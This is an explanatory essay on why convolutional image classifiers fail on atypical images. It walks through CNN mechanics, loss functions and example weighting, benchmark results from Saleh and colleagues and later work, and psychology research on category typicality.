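# Why convolutional neural networks fail on atypical images, and whether typicality measures can improve out-of-distribution generalisation

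## What makes an image atypical, and how a convolutional network learns its categories

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. For most of the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small learned filters over the picture in many layers and then compute a score for each category. They did well on photographs similar to those they were trained on, but much worse on atypical images, which belong to their category but look unlike most of its members or show the object in unusual surroundings. Examples include a car shaped like a shoe and a sofa in the middle of a road. People usually name such objects correctly.

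Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016), in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, hypothesised that CNNs have this weakness because of "unstructured loss minimization", meaning that training reduces the total error without regard to how representative each picture is of its category. They proposed weighting training pictures according to how typical they look. Judging this proposal requires a little background in both machine learning and psychology.

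### What the network computes

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) use the example of a 32 × 32 pixel picture, which contains 3,072 numbers. A filter is a smaller block of numbers, here 5 × 5 × 3. The network lays the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each of the filter's 75 numbers by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and stores the result. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a side of 32, so the results form a 28 × 28 grid called an activation map, and six filters produce six maps. Values in a map are high where the patch of picture resembles the filter's pattern.

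Next the network sets every negative value to zero, a step called ReLU, and passes the stack of maps to another layer, which filters them in the same way. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. First-layer filters often come to respond to edges at a particular angle or to pairs of opposing colours. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters. They can do this because each value deeper in the network depends on a wider patch of the picture: 5 pixels across after one layer of these filters, 9 after two. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that every output depends on every input. They turn the last maps into one score per category, and the network chooses the category with the highest score.

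Training sets all of a network's adjustable numbers, including those in its filters, so nobody writes the filters by hand. A layer of ten such filters has 760 of these numbers, 76 for each filter, and whole networks have millions.

According to Li and colleagues, CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a network design that came from language processing, have dominated since 2021. But transformers that classify images usually train on the same kind of loss as CNNs, so a fault in the loss would affect them too.

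### Training and the two losses

Training starts from a large collection of photographs, each labelled with its category. The network scores some of the photographs, and a formula called the loss combines the scores and the correct labels into a single number that is large when the scores are bad. An algorithm then changes each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the loss. This cycle repeats, and one pass through the whole collection is called an epoch. Afterwards, the developers measure accuracy on new photographs. The loss over the whole collection is the average of the losses on individual photographs, and a photograph influences the finished network only through its own term in that average.

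The usual choice of loss is softmax cross-entropy. Write s_j for the score of category j and s_y for the score of the correct category. Then

softmax cross-entropy = −log( exp(s_y) / Σ_j exp(s_j) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph that scores 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Exponentiating these scores gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and almost 0. The correct answer is cat, so the loss is −log(0.13), or 2.04. A network that gave equal probability to ten categories would have a loss of about 2.3 on every picture.

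The other loss that matters here is the multi-class hinge loss. It depends on the gap φ between the correct category's score and the best wrong one:

φ = s_y − (highest s_j among the wrong categories)

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − φ)

For the cat photograph φ is 3.2 − 5.1 = −1.9, and the loss is 2.9. Krishna (2026), in *Loss Functions*, adds a photograph of a car with the scores cat 1.3, car 4.9 and frog 2.0. There φ is 2.9, comfortably above 1, and the hinge loss is exactly zero. Softmax cross-entropy on the same three scores comes to about 0.08, which is small but still leaves something to reduce. (Textbooks give the hinge loss in more than one form. Krishna sums a penalty over all the wrong categories, while Saleh and colleagues count only the highest-scoring wrong one. The two versions agree on the cat and the car, but on a third photograph, a frog that scores below both wrong categories,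 they give 12.9 and 6.6.)

The gap φ can also be understood geometrically. If every possible image is a point in a space, the decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie and the classifier switches from one category to another. An image's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of that boundary, and φ measures the margin in units of score. The car has a margin of 2.9, and the cat, at −1.9, is on the wrong side. Under the hinge loss, an image with a margin of 1 or more has no effect on training. Under softmax cross-entropy, its effect shrinks as the margin grows but never quite reaches zero. The network therefore learns mostly from images that are near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

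Example weighting changes the balance by multiplying each image's loss by a factor of its own. Saleh and colleagues write the factor as τ, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

L = Σ_n τ(x_n) × loss(x_n)

where x_n is the n-th training image. Ordinary training amounts to setting every τ to 1. Doubling τ for the cat photograph raises its contribution from 2.9 to 5.8 and doubles its pull on the network. Doubling it for the car photograph achieves nothing under the hinge loss, since twice zero is zero. A weight can only amplify a loss that is already there.

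For an experiment like this, researchers usually fine-tune a large network that has already been trained instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the network further on new images, often changing only the last layers. Saleh and colleagues started with AlexNet, a well-known CNN from 2012, and in their main runs retrained only its last fully connected layer, for six categories: aeroplane, boat, car, chair, motorbike and sofa. The filters below that layer kept the values they had learned in unweighted training.

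### Typicality

Typicality is the degree to which something is a good example of its category. Robins are very typical birds, while penguins and ostriches are atypical ones. People make such judgements readily and agree on them fairly well. In *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, Uyeda and Mandler (1980) had 50 students rate each of 30 birds from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The robin averaged 2.16, the chicken 4.32 and the vulture 4.74. People also categorise atypical instances more slowly and less accurately, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts among the field's robust findings. Human vision therefore has a typicality gap too, though according to Saleh and colleagues it is smaller than that of convolutional networks.

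Psychologists have two main accounts of where these judgements come from. According to prototype theory, a person stores a summary of the properties a category's members usually have, and a new object is typical to the extent that it resembles this summary. A penguin is therefore a marginal bird because it cannot fly. According to exemplar theory, as *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* describes it, people represent a category by its individual members and judge a new item by its similarity to the ones they have met. The dispute has softened over time, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports general acceptance that both kinds of stored information play a part, along with causal knowledge about how things work.

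On either account, typicality is a matter of degree. It also differs from the margin. A car that shares many features with a boat is atypical and probably lies near the boundary between the two categories. A car covered in fur is also atypical, but the fur doesn't make it more like a boat, or like any other category on a short list. Saleh and colleagues base much of their argument on the claim that atypical examples depart from the centre of their category in many directions, only some of which lead to the boundary.

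### Problem images of other kinds

Several other sorts of picture also trip up classifiers, and it is easy to lump them together with atypical ones.

Mislabelled images can be mistaken for atypical ones. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a boat is labelled "car" in the training set. A network that recognises the boat will incur a large loss, and a formula that compares the photograph with the other images labelled "car" will score it as highly atypical. Giving extra weight to unusual-looking training images therefore also gives extra weight to mislabelled ones, unless someone has checked the labels.

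An adversarially altered image begins as a picture that the network classifies correctly, and someone then calculates a small change to the pixels that makes the network misclassify it. Saleh and colleagues cite 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues in which changes too slight for people to notice produced radically different classifications. The object and scene may be entirely ordinary, but the pattern of tiny changes is unusual, and a person chose it to cause the error.

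Some pictures belong to classes the model never learned. A network with outputs for six kinds of vehicle and furniture has no correct output for a giraffe, so the best a system can do is flag the picture as outside its categories. In a more extreme case, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) generated patterns by computer that people could not recognise as anything, yet a CNN assigned them to categories with 99.99% confidence. By contrast, an atypical image always belongs to one of the network's categories, so accuracy is a fair measure. Accuracy on images whose source or mix differs from that of the training images is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, and performance on atypical images is one form of it.

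Finally, corrupted images are pictures damaged by noise, blur or heavy compression. A three-wheeled car is atypical even in a sharp photograph, while blurring a photograph of a family saloon corrupts the image without changing how typical the car is. An image can be both atypical and corrupted, and a collection gathered from the web will probably contain some that are.

### The reasons people give

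For *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images*, Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues (2015) asked people what made images look strange. They call images "abnormal" and objects, scenes and contexts "atypical", but often use the words interchangeably. They pooled three existing collections of odd pictures and roughly doubled the total with web searches for phrases such as "strange street" and "weird living room". After removing duplicates and very poor pictures, they had 1,001 images.

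In the first phase of the study, four people each viewed a different set of the images in person, judged whether each image was abnormal, and explained why in their own words. The researchers merged two explanations only when both clearly meant the same thing, and ended with 21 reasons. In the second phase, 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ticked every reason that applied to each image they saw. They could also write in their own reason, or say that an image looked abnormal but they couldn't explain why. Six workers judged each image. The researchers showed some images to the same worker twice to check for consistency, and dropped workers who seemed to answer at random.

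The researchers averaged the six responses for each image, giving it a list of 21 numbers, one per reason. They then clustered the images with Ward's method, which starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. Three large clusters stood out, each corresponding to a different set of reasons.

| Kind of abnormality | Reasons |
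|---|---|
| Object-centred (15) | Unexpected, oddly shaped, misplaced or missing part; incomplete object; body posture; mixture of object classes; shape with no name; unknown object; object in the shape of another object; odd pattern, colour, material, texture or contour |
| Context-centred (4) | Unusual size; strange location; unusual pose; odd combination of objects and scene |
| Scene-centred (2) | Strange event; strange scene |

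Saleh and colleagues found the same three clusters when they varied the settings of the procedure, so the grouping is probably not an accident of the method. It does depend on the material, though. Four people supplied the list of reasons, which Saleh and colleagues acknowledge may not be universal, and earlier researchers or a search engine had already singled out the pictures as odd. Most cases are object-centred, making up 627 of the 990 images that the researchers later sorted by main reason, going by the majority of annotators. A couple of the reasons, such as "unknown object", also fit awkwardly with the idea that an atypical image belongs to a known category.

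The three kinds of atypical image pose different problems for a classifier. A furry car is itself an unusual object. A car on a roof is an ordinary object in unusual surroundings, so a network that relies only on the object should still classify it correctly. The 2016 weighting experiment used atypical test images from an earlier collection by members of the same group. That collection concentrated on strange objects, so the experiment's results apply mainly to that kind.

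In that experiment's preliminary tests, ready-made CNNs made far more errors on the strange objects than on ordinary photographs. Why does training that works well for ordinary photographs leave a network weak on valid but unusual ones? Does it help to use a measure of typicality in training to weight, select or add images?

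## Tests of trained classifiers on unusual but valid images

Most of the evidence that CNNs do badly on atypical images comes from testing trained networks on typical and atypical images of the same categories and comparing the scores. Saleh and colleagues did this in 2016 with five well-known CNNs, using a collection of atypical images that two of the researchers had helped gather a few years earlier.

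### The Abnormal Object Dataset

Saleh, Farhadi and Elgammal collected the pictures by searching Google and Yahoo images for "abnormal", "strange", "weird" or "unusual" together with the name of a category from PASCAL, a standard collection of labelled photographs (*Object-Centric Anomaly Detection by Attribute-Based Reasoning*, 2013). From the top results they removed duplicates, irrelevant pictures and very poor ones. Odd pictures were scarce, and in some categories they were odd in unhelpful ways. According to *Abnormal Object Recognition* (2014), a longer account of the same work, a search for "abnormal people" usually returned abnormal faces. The researchers therefore kept only the six categories for which they could find at least 100 pictures each, giving a dataset of 617 images.

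Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged whether each picture seemed abnormal, which of the six categories fitted it best and what made it odd. Unusual shape was the most common reason in every category, followed by texture or material. The workers agreed much more on whether a picture was abnormal than on what object it showed, and Saleh and colleagues accept that some of these pictures may have no single correct category. A network's error rate on this dataset therefore probably includes some answers that a sensible person might also have given.

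### Five networks on three sets of pictures

The 2016 test covered AlexNet, OverFeat, the reference network of the Caffe software (a near copy of AlexNet), and VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have 16 and 19 layers. All five had been trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection with over a million labelled training images, and were not retrained for the test.

For comparison, Saleh and colleagues took 8,570 images from the 2015 ImageNet detection challenge, a contest in finding objects within pictures. They describe these images as typical in appearance but report no ratings to confirm it. None of the images had been in the networks' training set. The table gives top-1 errors, the percentage of images for which the network's highest-scoring category was wrong. The first column gives the networks' published errors on ImageNet's own validation images, which cover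 all 1,000 categories.

| Network | ImageNet validation | Typical images | Atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.1 | 49.5 | 74.96 |
| OverFeat | 35.1 | 45.36 | 75.62 |
| Caffe | 39.4 | 51.88 | 77.12 |
| VGG-16 | 30.9 | 44.04 | 77.82 |
| VGG-19 | 30.5 | 43.72 | 76.35 |

All five networks misclassified between 75% and 78% of the atypical pictures, although the error on ImageNet fell by nearly nine points between the Caffe network and VGG-19. The typicality gap is about 25 points for AlexNet and 33 for VGG-19, because VGG-19 does better on typical pictures but no better on atypical ones.

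With only 617 pictures, an error rate near 75% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The test is therefore too small to rank the five networks on atypical pictures, and VGG-19 may not be worse than AlexNet. But a gain as large as the one on ImageNet would probably have shown up in this test.

Top-5 error counts a picture as wrong only if the correct category is not among the network's five highest-scoring ones. All five networks had top-5 errors of 46–47% on the atypical pictures and 22–27% on the typical ones. By this measure the gap is smaller for VGG-19 (19 points) than for AlexNet (23), so whether the gap widens from AlexNet to VGG-19 depends on the choice of score.

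It is also unclear which images produced these figures. The 2016 paper names the 617-image dataset, but Saleh and colleagues' 2015 paper on kinds of abnormality had already reported the same atypical error rates, to two decimal places, for their newer collection of 1,001 images. That collection includes strange scenes and misplaced objects, so if the table is based on it, the errors have a wider mixture of causes than the 2016 paper suggests.

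### Dataset bias and the list of possible answers

Classifiers are usually less accurate on pictures from a collection they weren't trained on, even if those pictures are ordinary. Photographers, search engines and editors all influence which pictures end up in a dataset and how they look, and a network can learn those patterns along with the objects. Saleh and colleagues concluded that this "dataset bias" was only a minor factor in their result. They argued that ImageNet is so large and varied that its biases should mostly cancel out. They also noted that the typical comparison set was new to the networks too, yet error on it was only 10 to 13 points higher than on ImageNet validation, against 37 to 47 points higher for the atypical pictures.

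The second reason is the better one, and later work supports it. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set built by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. According to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, accuracy on it is roughly 11–14% lower across many networks, though their ranking hardly changes. A drop about the size of the one Saleh and colleagues saw on typical pictures therefore seems normal for a new test set, but the drop on atypical pictures is about three times as large or more.

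The typical set is only a partial control because its images came from ImageNet's organisers, while the atypical images came from general web searches. The two sets therefore differ in source as well as typicality. A cleaner control would have used images from Google and Yahoo searches for plain "car" and "sofa", pruned in the same way.

The list of possible answers matters even more. A network with 1,000 outputs can label a car shaped like a shoe "running shoe". This counts as an error, and a network with six outputs, none of them a shoe, can't make it. Before trying any typicality weights, Saleh and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet on 16,153 ImageNet pictures of the six categories. It then classified 65.18% of the atypical pictures and 83.51% of the typical ones correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing. The error on atypical pictures fell from 75% to 35%, and the typicality gap from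 25 points to 18, so more than half of the original error came from the way Saleh and colleagues had set the task.

But limiting a classifier to a short list of answers does not by itself prevent errors on abnormal images. In their 2015 paper, Saleh and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on ordinary PASCAL pictures of the same six categories. It did well on ordinary test pictures but had an error of 67.25% on abnormal objects, even though the researchers supplied a box showing where each object was.

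The choice of training pictures also made a large difference. When Saleh and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet on 4,950 PASCAL pictures instead, again without weights, it classified only 48.40% of the atypical test pictures correctly. Its accuracy on the typical ones was 64.17%, about 19 points lower than after training on ImageNet. The PASCAL pictures were fewer and, according to Saleh and colleagues, more uniform, so this comparison can't isolate dataset bias. But it weakens the claim that bias hardly matters, because the PASCAL-trained network did much worse on the typical test pictures, which came from ImageNet.

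The typicality gap was 16 points in one six-category run and 18 in the other. These figures are a better estimate of the effect than the more readily quoted 75% error rate.

### Larger tests since 2018

A test with six categories and a few hundred web pictures is narrow, and other researchers soon built larger ones. Beery, Van Horn and Perona, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), tested classifiers on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and found that they made many more errors at camera sites missing from the training set. Alcorn and colleagues, in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), rendered 3D models of familiar objects such as school buses from many angles and showed that networks often failed when the object was tilted or overturned. Barbu and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet by asking people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions about the rotation,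 viewpoint and room. This produced some 50,000 pictures in which the usual link between an object and its surroundings was deliberately weakened.

ImageNet-A contains about 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet categories, chosen because a standard classifier gets them wrong. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes them as involving unusual appearances, viewpoints and backgrounds. Many would count as atypical on any definition. But choosing images this way guarantees a low score for the network used to select them, and similar networks will tend to score low too. ObjectNet's scores are easier to interpret because its makers set the conditions before measuring accuracy.

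Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of many models on shifted test sets against their accuracy on the original one. The points often lay close to a straight line, so a model that did better on ordinary pictures usually did better on the new ones too. They called models above that line effectively robust. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the same term for the shifted accuracy divided by the ordinary accuracy. By that measure, AlexNet's accuracy on the atypical pictures of 2016 is 50% of its typical accuracy, and VGG-19's is 42%. The 2016 table shows no gain on atypical pictures, which looks like an exception to the straight-line pattern, but five networks within nine points of each other on ImageNet are too few to establish one.

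In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) report that classifiers averaged 27.13% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 19.69% on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated images checked by people. The classifiers were openly available models of moderate size, with at most 304 million parameters. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional, and the rest are transformers. Much larger models trained on billions of captioned web images have scored far higher on ImageNet-A since 2022, so the 27% average reflects everyday classifiers rather than the best achievable accuracy.

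Sivakumar and colleagues also built their own test. It starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes edits that add another object, change the dragonfly's appearance or move it to a new setting. A filter discards captions that read unnaturally, an image generator draws the others, and an object detector rejects pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly. The researchers keep the remaining picture on which ResNet-50 has the highest loss, then edit its caption again. In one comparison, four classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one edit, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. On pictures generated from unedited captions, accuracy sometimes rose and never fell by more than 1%, so the artificial look of the pictures does not explain the drop.

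These drops may somewhat overstate the classifiers' failures, for two reasons. First, seven people checked 699 of the generated images and found that about one in six of those the detector had accepted didn't contain the labelled object. Keeping the image with the highest loss probably makes such errors more common in the final test. Second, the edits that reduced accuracy most added another object. The most common was a hot-air balloon, which lowered the accuracy of three classifiers by 11.9 points. ImageNet has a balloon category, so a network that must give one answer may name the balloon even if it also recognised the dragonfly.

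### Measuring typicality by the company an object keeps

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, avoid the single-answer problem by using models that can report every object in a scene. They also measure how unusual an image is with a number instead of relying on the search term "weird". They study context, so the objects are ordinary and only their combinations are unusual, such as a skateboard with a cat or a cow with a clock. They use the term typicality bias for a model's tendency to rely on an object's familiar neighbours instead of on the object.

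The number is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more or less often two categories appear in the same picture than they would by chance. If p(a) is the share of pictures containing category a, p(b) the share containing b, and p(a, b) the share containing both, then

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ] / ( −log p(a, b) )

Suppose category a appears in 10% of pictures, b in 5%, and both together in 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of pictures, so they actually do so four times as often. NPMI is therefore log 4 (1.39) divided by −log 0.02 (3.91), or about 0.35. It would be zero if they shared exactly 0.5% of pictures, and about −0.23 if they shared only 0.1%. The maximum is 1, for categories that always appear together, and the limit for categories that never do is −1. Dividing by −log p(a, b) keeps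 every score within this range, so Gairola and colleagues can compare rare categories such as toasters with common ones such as people.

They used the 117,266 annotated training images in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, to compute NPMI for every pair of its 80 object categories. Toaster and microwave are a typical pair, toaster and car are an atypical pair, and toaster and giraffe never occur together.

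Next they divided COCO's validation pictures into two groups. For each category, which they call the anchor, they ranked the other eligible categories by NPMI and took the top fifth as typical partners and the bottom fifth as atypical ones. A picture is in the anchor's typical group if it contains the anchor and at least one typical partner but no atypical partner. The atypical group follows the reverse rule. This gave 389 atypical pictures and 3,501 typical ones. The researchers kept 465 of the typical ones so that the groups roughly matched for each anchor. The typical partners have an average NPMI of 0.21 and the atypical ones −0.23. With the frequencies in the example above, a typical partner would appear with the anchor about two and a half times as often as chance predicts, and an atypical partner about a fifth as often.

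Photographs can test only some combinations of objects, because nearly half of all pairs of categories never occur together in the validation set. Gairola and colleagues therefore built STRANGE-Bench, a benchmark of 5,523 generated scenes. For each scene, a program picks an anchor and up to five partners, either all typical or all atypical. A small language model usually plans the layout and writes a caption, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws the scene. Other models then check that every requested object is present and look for unrequested ones. Only 44.6% of the drawn scenes entered the benchmark. One group of scenes pairs the anchor with partners that, with some exceptions, never appear with it in COCO's training images.

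### Gaps in five families of models

Gairola and colleagues tested five families of models. Some are detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The researchers scored detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects and ranks its correct boxes above its false ones. They also used DINOv3, an image network that learned without labels, and trained one new layer on top of it to recognise the COCO categories. They scored this model by F1, which combines the share of objects found with the share of answers that are right. They scored CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images, by an average precision over categories.

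| Model | Image network | Typicality gap on COCO photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO with ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO with Swin-L (three versions) | Transformer | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Grounding DINO with Swin-B | Transformer | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with one trained layer | Transformer | 8.6 |
| CLIP | Transformer | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Transformer | 11.0 |

The fifth family consists of chatbot-like models that answer questions about images. The model tested from this family, LLaVA-OneVision, also uses transformers. Its gaps on the artificial scenes were smaller than those of the other models and didn't grow as the scenes became more crowded.

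Only one row of the table has a convolutional image network, the ResNet-50 version of Co-DINO, and a transformer does the rest of the detection there. Co-DINO has a much smaller gap with Swin-L, a transformer, than with ResNet-50, but Swin-L is also a far larger network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of size. The other rows use different scores and shouldn't be ranked against each other, but they show that other kinds of network share the weakness.

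The existence of a gap is much better supported than its exact size. The atypical photographs are few, and 28 of the 64 anchors that could be tested have fewer than three. The researchers compared the top and bottom fifths with other cuts, using a Co-DINO detector with ResNet-50 and standard training. The gap was 9.2 points with fifths, 3.9 with the top and bottom 30%, and 4.9 with tenths. If the gap depended only on how atypical the partners were, tenths should have given the largest one, since they contrast the most extreme partners. The pattern looks more like noise from small samples. Still, a gap appeared at every cut and for all eight training methods they compared. It also remained when they ranked the partners by NPMI from another large collection, Objects365, although it shrank by between 0.5 and 3.9 points.

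The artificial scenes provide larger samples and show more clearly what goes wrong. Gairola and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv3 network on COCO in the standard way. Unusual backgrounds did not lower its score on objects shown alone, which was 91.3 with natural backgrounds and 92.0 with unusual ones. With four typical partner objects it still scored 88.6, but with four atypical ones it scored 48.0, a gap of about 40 points. The convolutional Co-DINO detector had the same problem to a lesser degree, with its gap rising from 2.9 points for lone objects to 8.2 with four partners.

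Scale had mixed effects. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion captioned pictures and CLIP on 400 million, yet OpenCLIP's gap was larger by 1.5 points on photographs and 3.9 on artificial scenes. Three generations of DINO, each trained on far more pictures than the last, had average gaps on the artificial scenes of 19.3, 21.5 and 23.9 points. Their training methods also changed, so the extra data may not be responsible. Among networks trained on the same data, larger ones had smaller gaps. Between the smallest and largest models, the gap fell from 28.1 to 19.8 points for DINOv3 and from 16.5 to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, though most of OpenCLIP's improvement came before the largest size.

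### Comparing people with a classifier

A network might misclassify a generated image of a giraffe beside a toaster simply because the giraffe is badly drawn. To test this, Gairola and colleagues showed volunteers 200 generated scenes and asked them to list every category they could identify. Half of the scenes contained one object in a natural setting. The other half came from the group that combines an anchor object with objects that rarely or never appear with it in COCO.

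The volunteers named the anchor in 98.3% of the lone-object scenes and 97.3% of the strange ones, a drop of 1.0 percentage point. The fine-tuned DINOv3 network recognised it in 98.0% of the lone-object scenes and 67.0% of the strange ones, a drop of 31.0 points. Badly drawn objects would have troubled people too, so poor drawing can't explain most of the network's drop. Unlike the 2016 test, this comparison includes a human score on the same pictures by the same measure.

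The human figures are averages over three people. The researchers left out a fourth, who had approved almost everything in a separate check of picture quality, though that person's answers here were much like the others'. The scenes came from an earlier version of the benchmark with looser checks. The network also had to give the anchor a score of at least 0.5 to count as recognising it, so some of its misses may be cases where it favoured the right answer but scored it below 0.5. That can't fully explain the misses, because CLIP and the detectors have typicality gaps on scores that use no such cut-off.

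In another part of the study, five people read pairs of category names without pictures and rated how often the two things occur in the same real scene. Their ratings followed NPMI closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so NPMI is a reasonable proxy for what people expect to see together. It doesn't measure how good an example of its category an object is, so a fur-covered car in a car park would count as typical.

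### From errors to their causes

The artificial scenes come close to an experiment on what causes errors. The typical and atypical scenes have the same number of partners and objects of similar size, and differ mainly in which objects appear together, so when the score falls only for the atypical scenes, the unusual combination is very likely the cause. Gairola and colleagues also tested the effect of arrangement, such as a rider beside a horse instead of on it, and found no measurable effect in 221 scenes.

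We cannot tell from trained networks' test scores why the networks come to depend on familiar combinations, because three possible explanations all predict a typicality gap. The loss may be at fault, as Saleh and colleagues proposed. The training images may contain too few unusual combinations for any method to learn from. Or the dependence may be reasonable, because context is often good evidence. In ordinary photographs, a blurred box next to a microwave is more likely to be a toaster than a suitcase, so a classifier that uses this context will be more accurate overall, even though it makes more mistakes in unusual kitchens.

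Comparing trained models does not isolate the cause of these failures, because the models differ in too many ways at once. The models in *Stranger Things* learned from different losses, some with category labels, some with captions and some with neither, and gaps appeared in all three groups. This is evidence against softmax cross-entropy as the specific cause. But all the models learned by minimising an average loss over a large dataset in which unusual images are rare, so the cause could still be loss minimisation in general or the scarcity of such images.

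A low score on pictures far from the training set also does not prove that distance caused the errors. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, points out that the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution pictures is arbitrary, and that distance from the training pictures often has little to do with difficulty. Two views of one object can differ in almost every pixel and still be easy to recognise, while an adversarial change too small to notice can make the network misclassify a picture. Besides typicality, the 2016 atypical pictures differ from the typical ones in source, in how clearly they belong to one category, and in how many wrong labels seem plausible. Separating these influences requires comparing networks that have the same design and use the same pictures but differ in one feature of their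 training, such as the weight given to each image.

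## Typicality in human judgement and in machine scores

A researcher who weights training images by typicality needs a score for every image and some reason to think the weighting will help. Saleh and colleagues took their reason from psychology, arguing that people learn a category mainly from typical examples and that this helps them recognise very odd members later. Experiments on human learning support only part of that argument. The formulas used to score typicality also measure different things and can rank the same images in opposite orders.

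### What makes an item typical to people

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) hypothesised that people find a member of a category more typical when it shares many features with other members and few with members of rival categories. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 items, 20 from each of six broad categories such as furniture, vehicles and fruit. They gave each attribute one point for every item in the category that had it, then added up the points for all of an item's attributes to get its family resemblance score. A car would gain many points for having wheels, since most vehicles have them, and few for any feature unique to cars.

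The scores put the items in nearly the same order as people's typicality ratings. Rank correlation, which compares two orderings, is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across the six categories. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two.

Rosch and Mervis then repeated the test with 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, spaced evenly from the best example to the worst. The correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. For chairs and cars, they also counted the attributes each picture shared with contrasting categories, such as sofas for chairs and trucks for cars. More typical pictures shared fewer, with correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

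That last figure qualifies the claim by Saleh and colleagues that only some atypical examples resemble another category. Rosch and Mervis's atypical cars mostly resembled other vehicles. But those were ordinary pictures that two judges thought were clearly cars. A collection of furry and shoe-shaped cars might well give a weaker correlation.

In real categories, items that resemble their fellow members also tend to differ from members of rival categories, so it is hard to tell which property matters more to typicality. Rosch and Mervis separated the two with made-up categories of letter strings. When the rival category shared no letters with the one being judged, people still rated the strings with the most family resemblance as the most typical. When all the strings had equal family resemblance, people rated those that shared letters with the rival category as less typical. Either property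 alone is therefore enough to make an item seem typical.

How often people see an object affects its typicality less than one might expect. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of rugs and tables. Its author sees both every day, but a table is a much more typical piece of furniture.

People also disagree about where categories end. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), had 30 students decide in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students were consistent about typical members and clear non-members (a chair is furniture, a cucumber is not), but on intermediate items such as bookends they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers. Some atypical training images will therefore have labels that reasonable people would dispute, even if nobody mislabelled them.

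### Learning from typical and from varied examples

People learn typical members of a category first. In one of Rosch and Mervis's experiments, students learned to sort letter strings into two categories, with feedback after each answer. They made an average of 2.4 errors on the strings with the most family resemblance and 9.5 on those with the least. Rosch, Simpson and Miller (1976) found the same advantage for typical items in three kinds of artificial category, while controlling how often people saw each item. Children also learn that good examples belong to a category before they learn that poor ones do.

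In these experiments, people studied typical and atypical items together, and the typical ones were easier. The 2016 argument depends on a different result, that people who learn from typical examples later recognise new and unusual members better than people who learn from a wider range. Saleh and colleagues cite Eleanor Rosch's 1978 chapter, *Principles of Categorization*, for the claim that children who learn from more typical samples later recognise a category's members better, but the chapter describes no such test. Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, also credit this finding to Rosch's experiments. The chapter reviews the evidence that people learn typical items sooner and respond to them faster. Rosch also warns in it that although people must learn prototypes, "they do not constitute any particular theory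 of category learning".

The 2016 paper also cites Rips (1975), who told people that one species of animal on an island had caught a disease and asked them to estimate how many of the other species would catch it. Their estimates were higher when the infected species was typical. This is evidence about how people generalise a new fact from one member of a category to others they already know, but it doesn't bear on how they learn to recognise unfamiliar members.

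The best support for the premise comes from Mervis and Pani (1980), who found that people learn made-up categories more easily from typical examples than from atypical ones. This is a reason to avoid teaching with atypical examples alone, but the finding doesn't show whether typical examples work better than a mixture.

Posner and Keele (1968) compared narrow and varied training. They made each category by randomly shifting the dots in a prototype pattern. Some people learned from slightly distorted patterns and others from more heavily distorted ones. The first group learned faster, but the second made fewer errors on new patterns that were even more distorted. Patterns closer to the prototype are more typical of the category, so people who had trained on the most typical examples were worse at recognising atypical ones.

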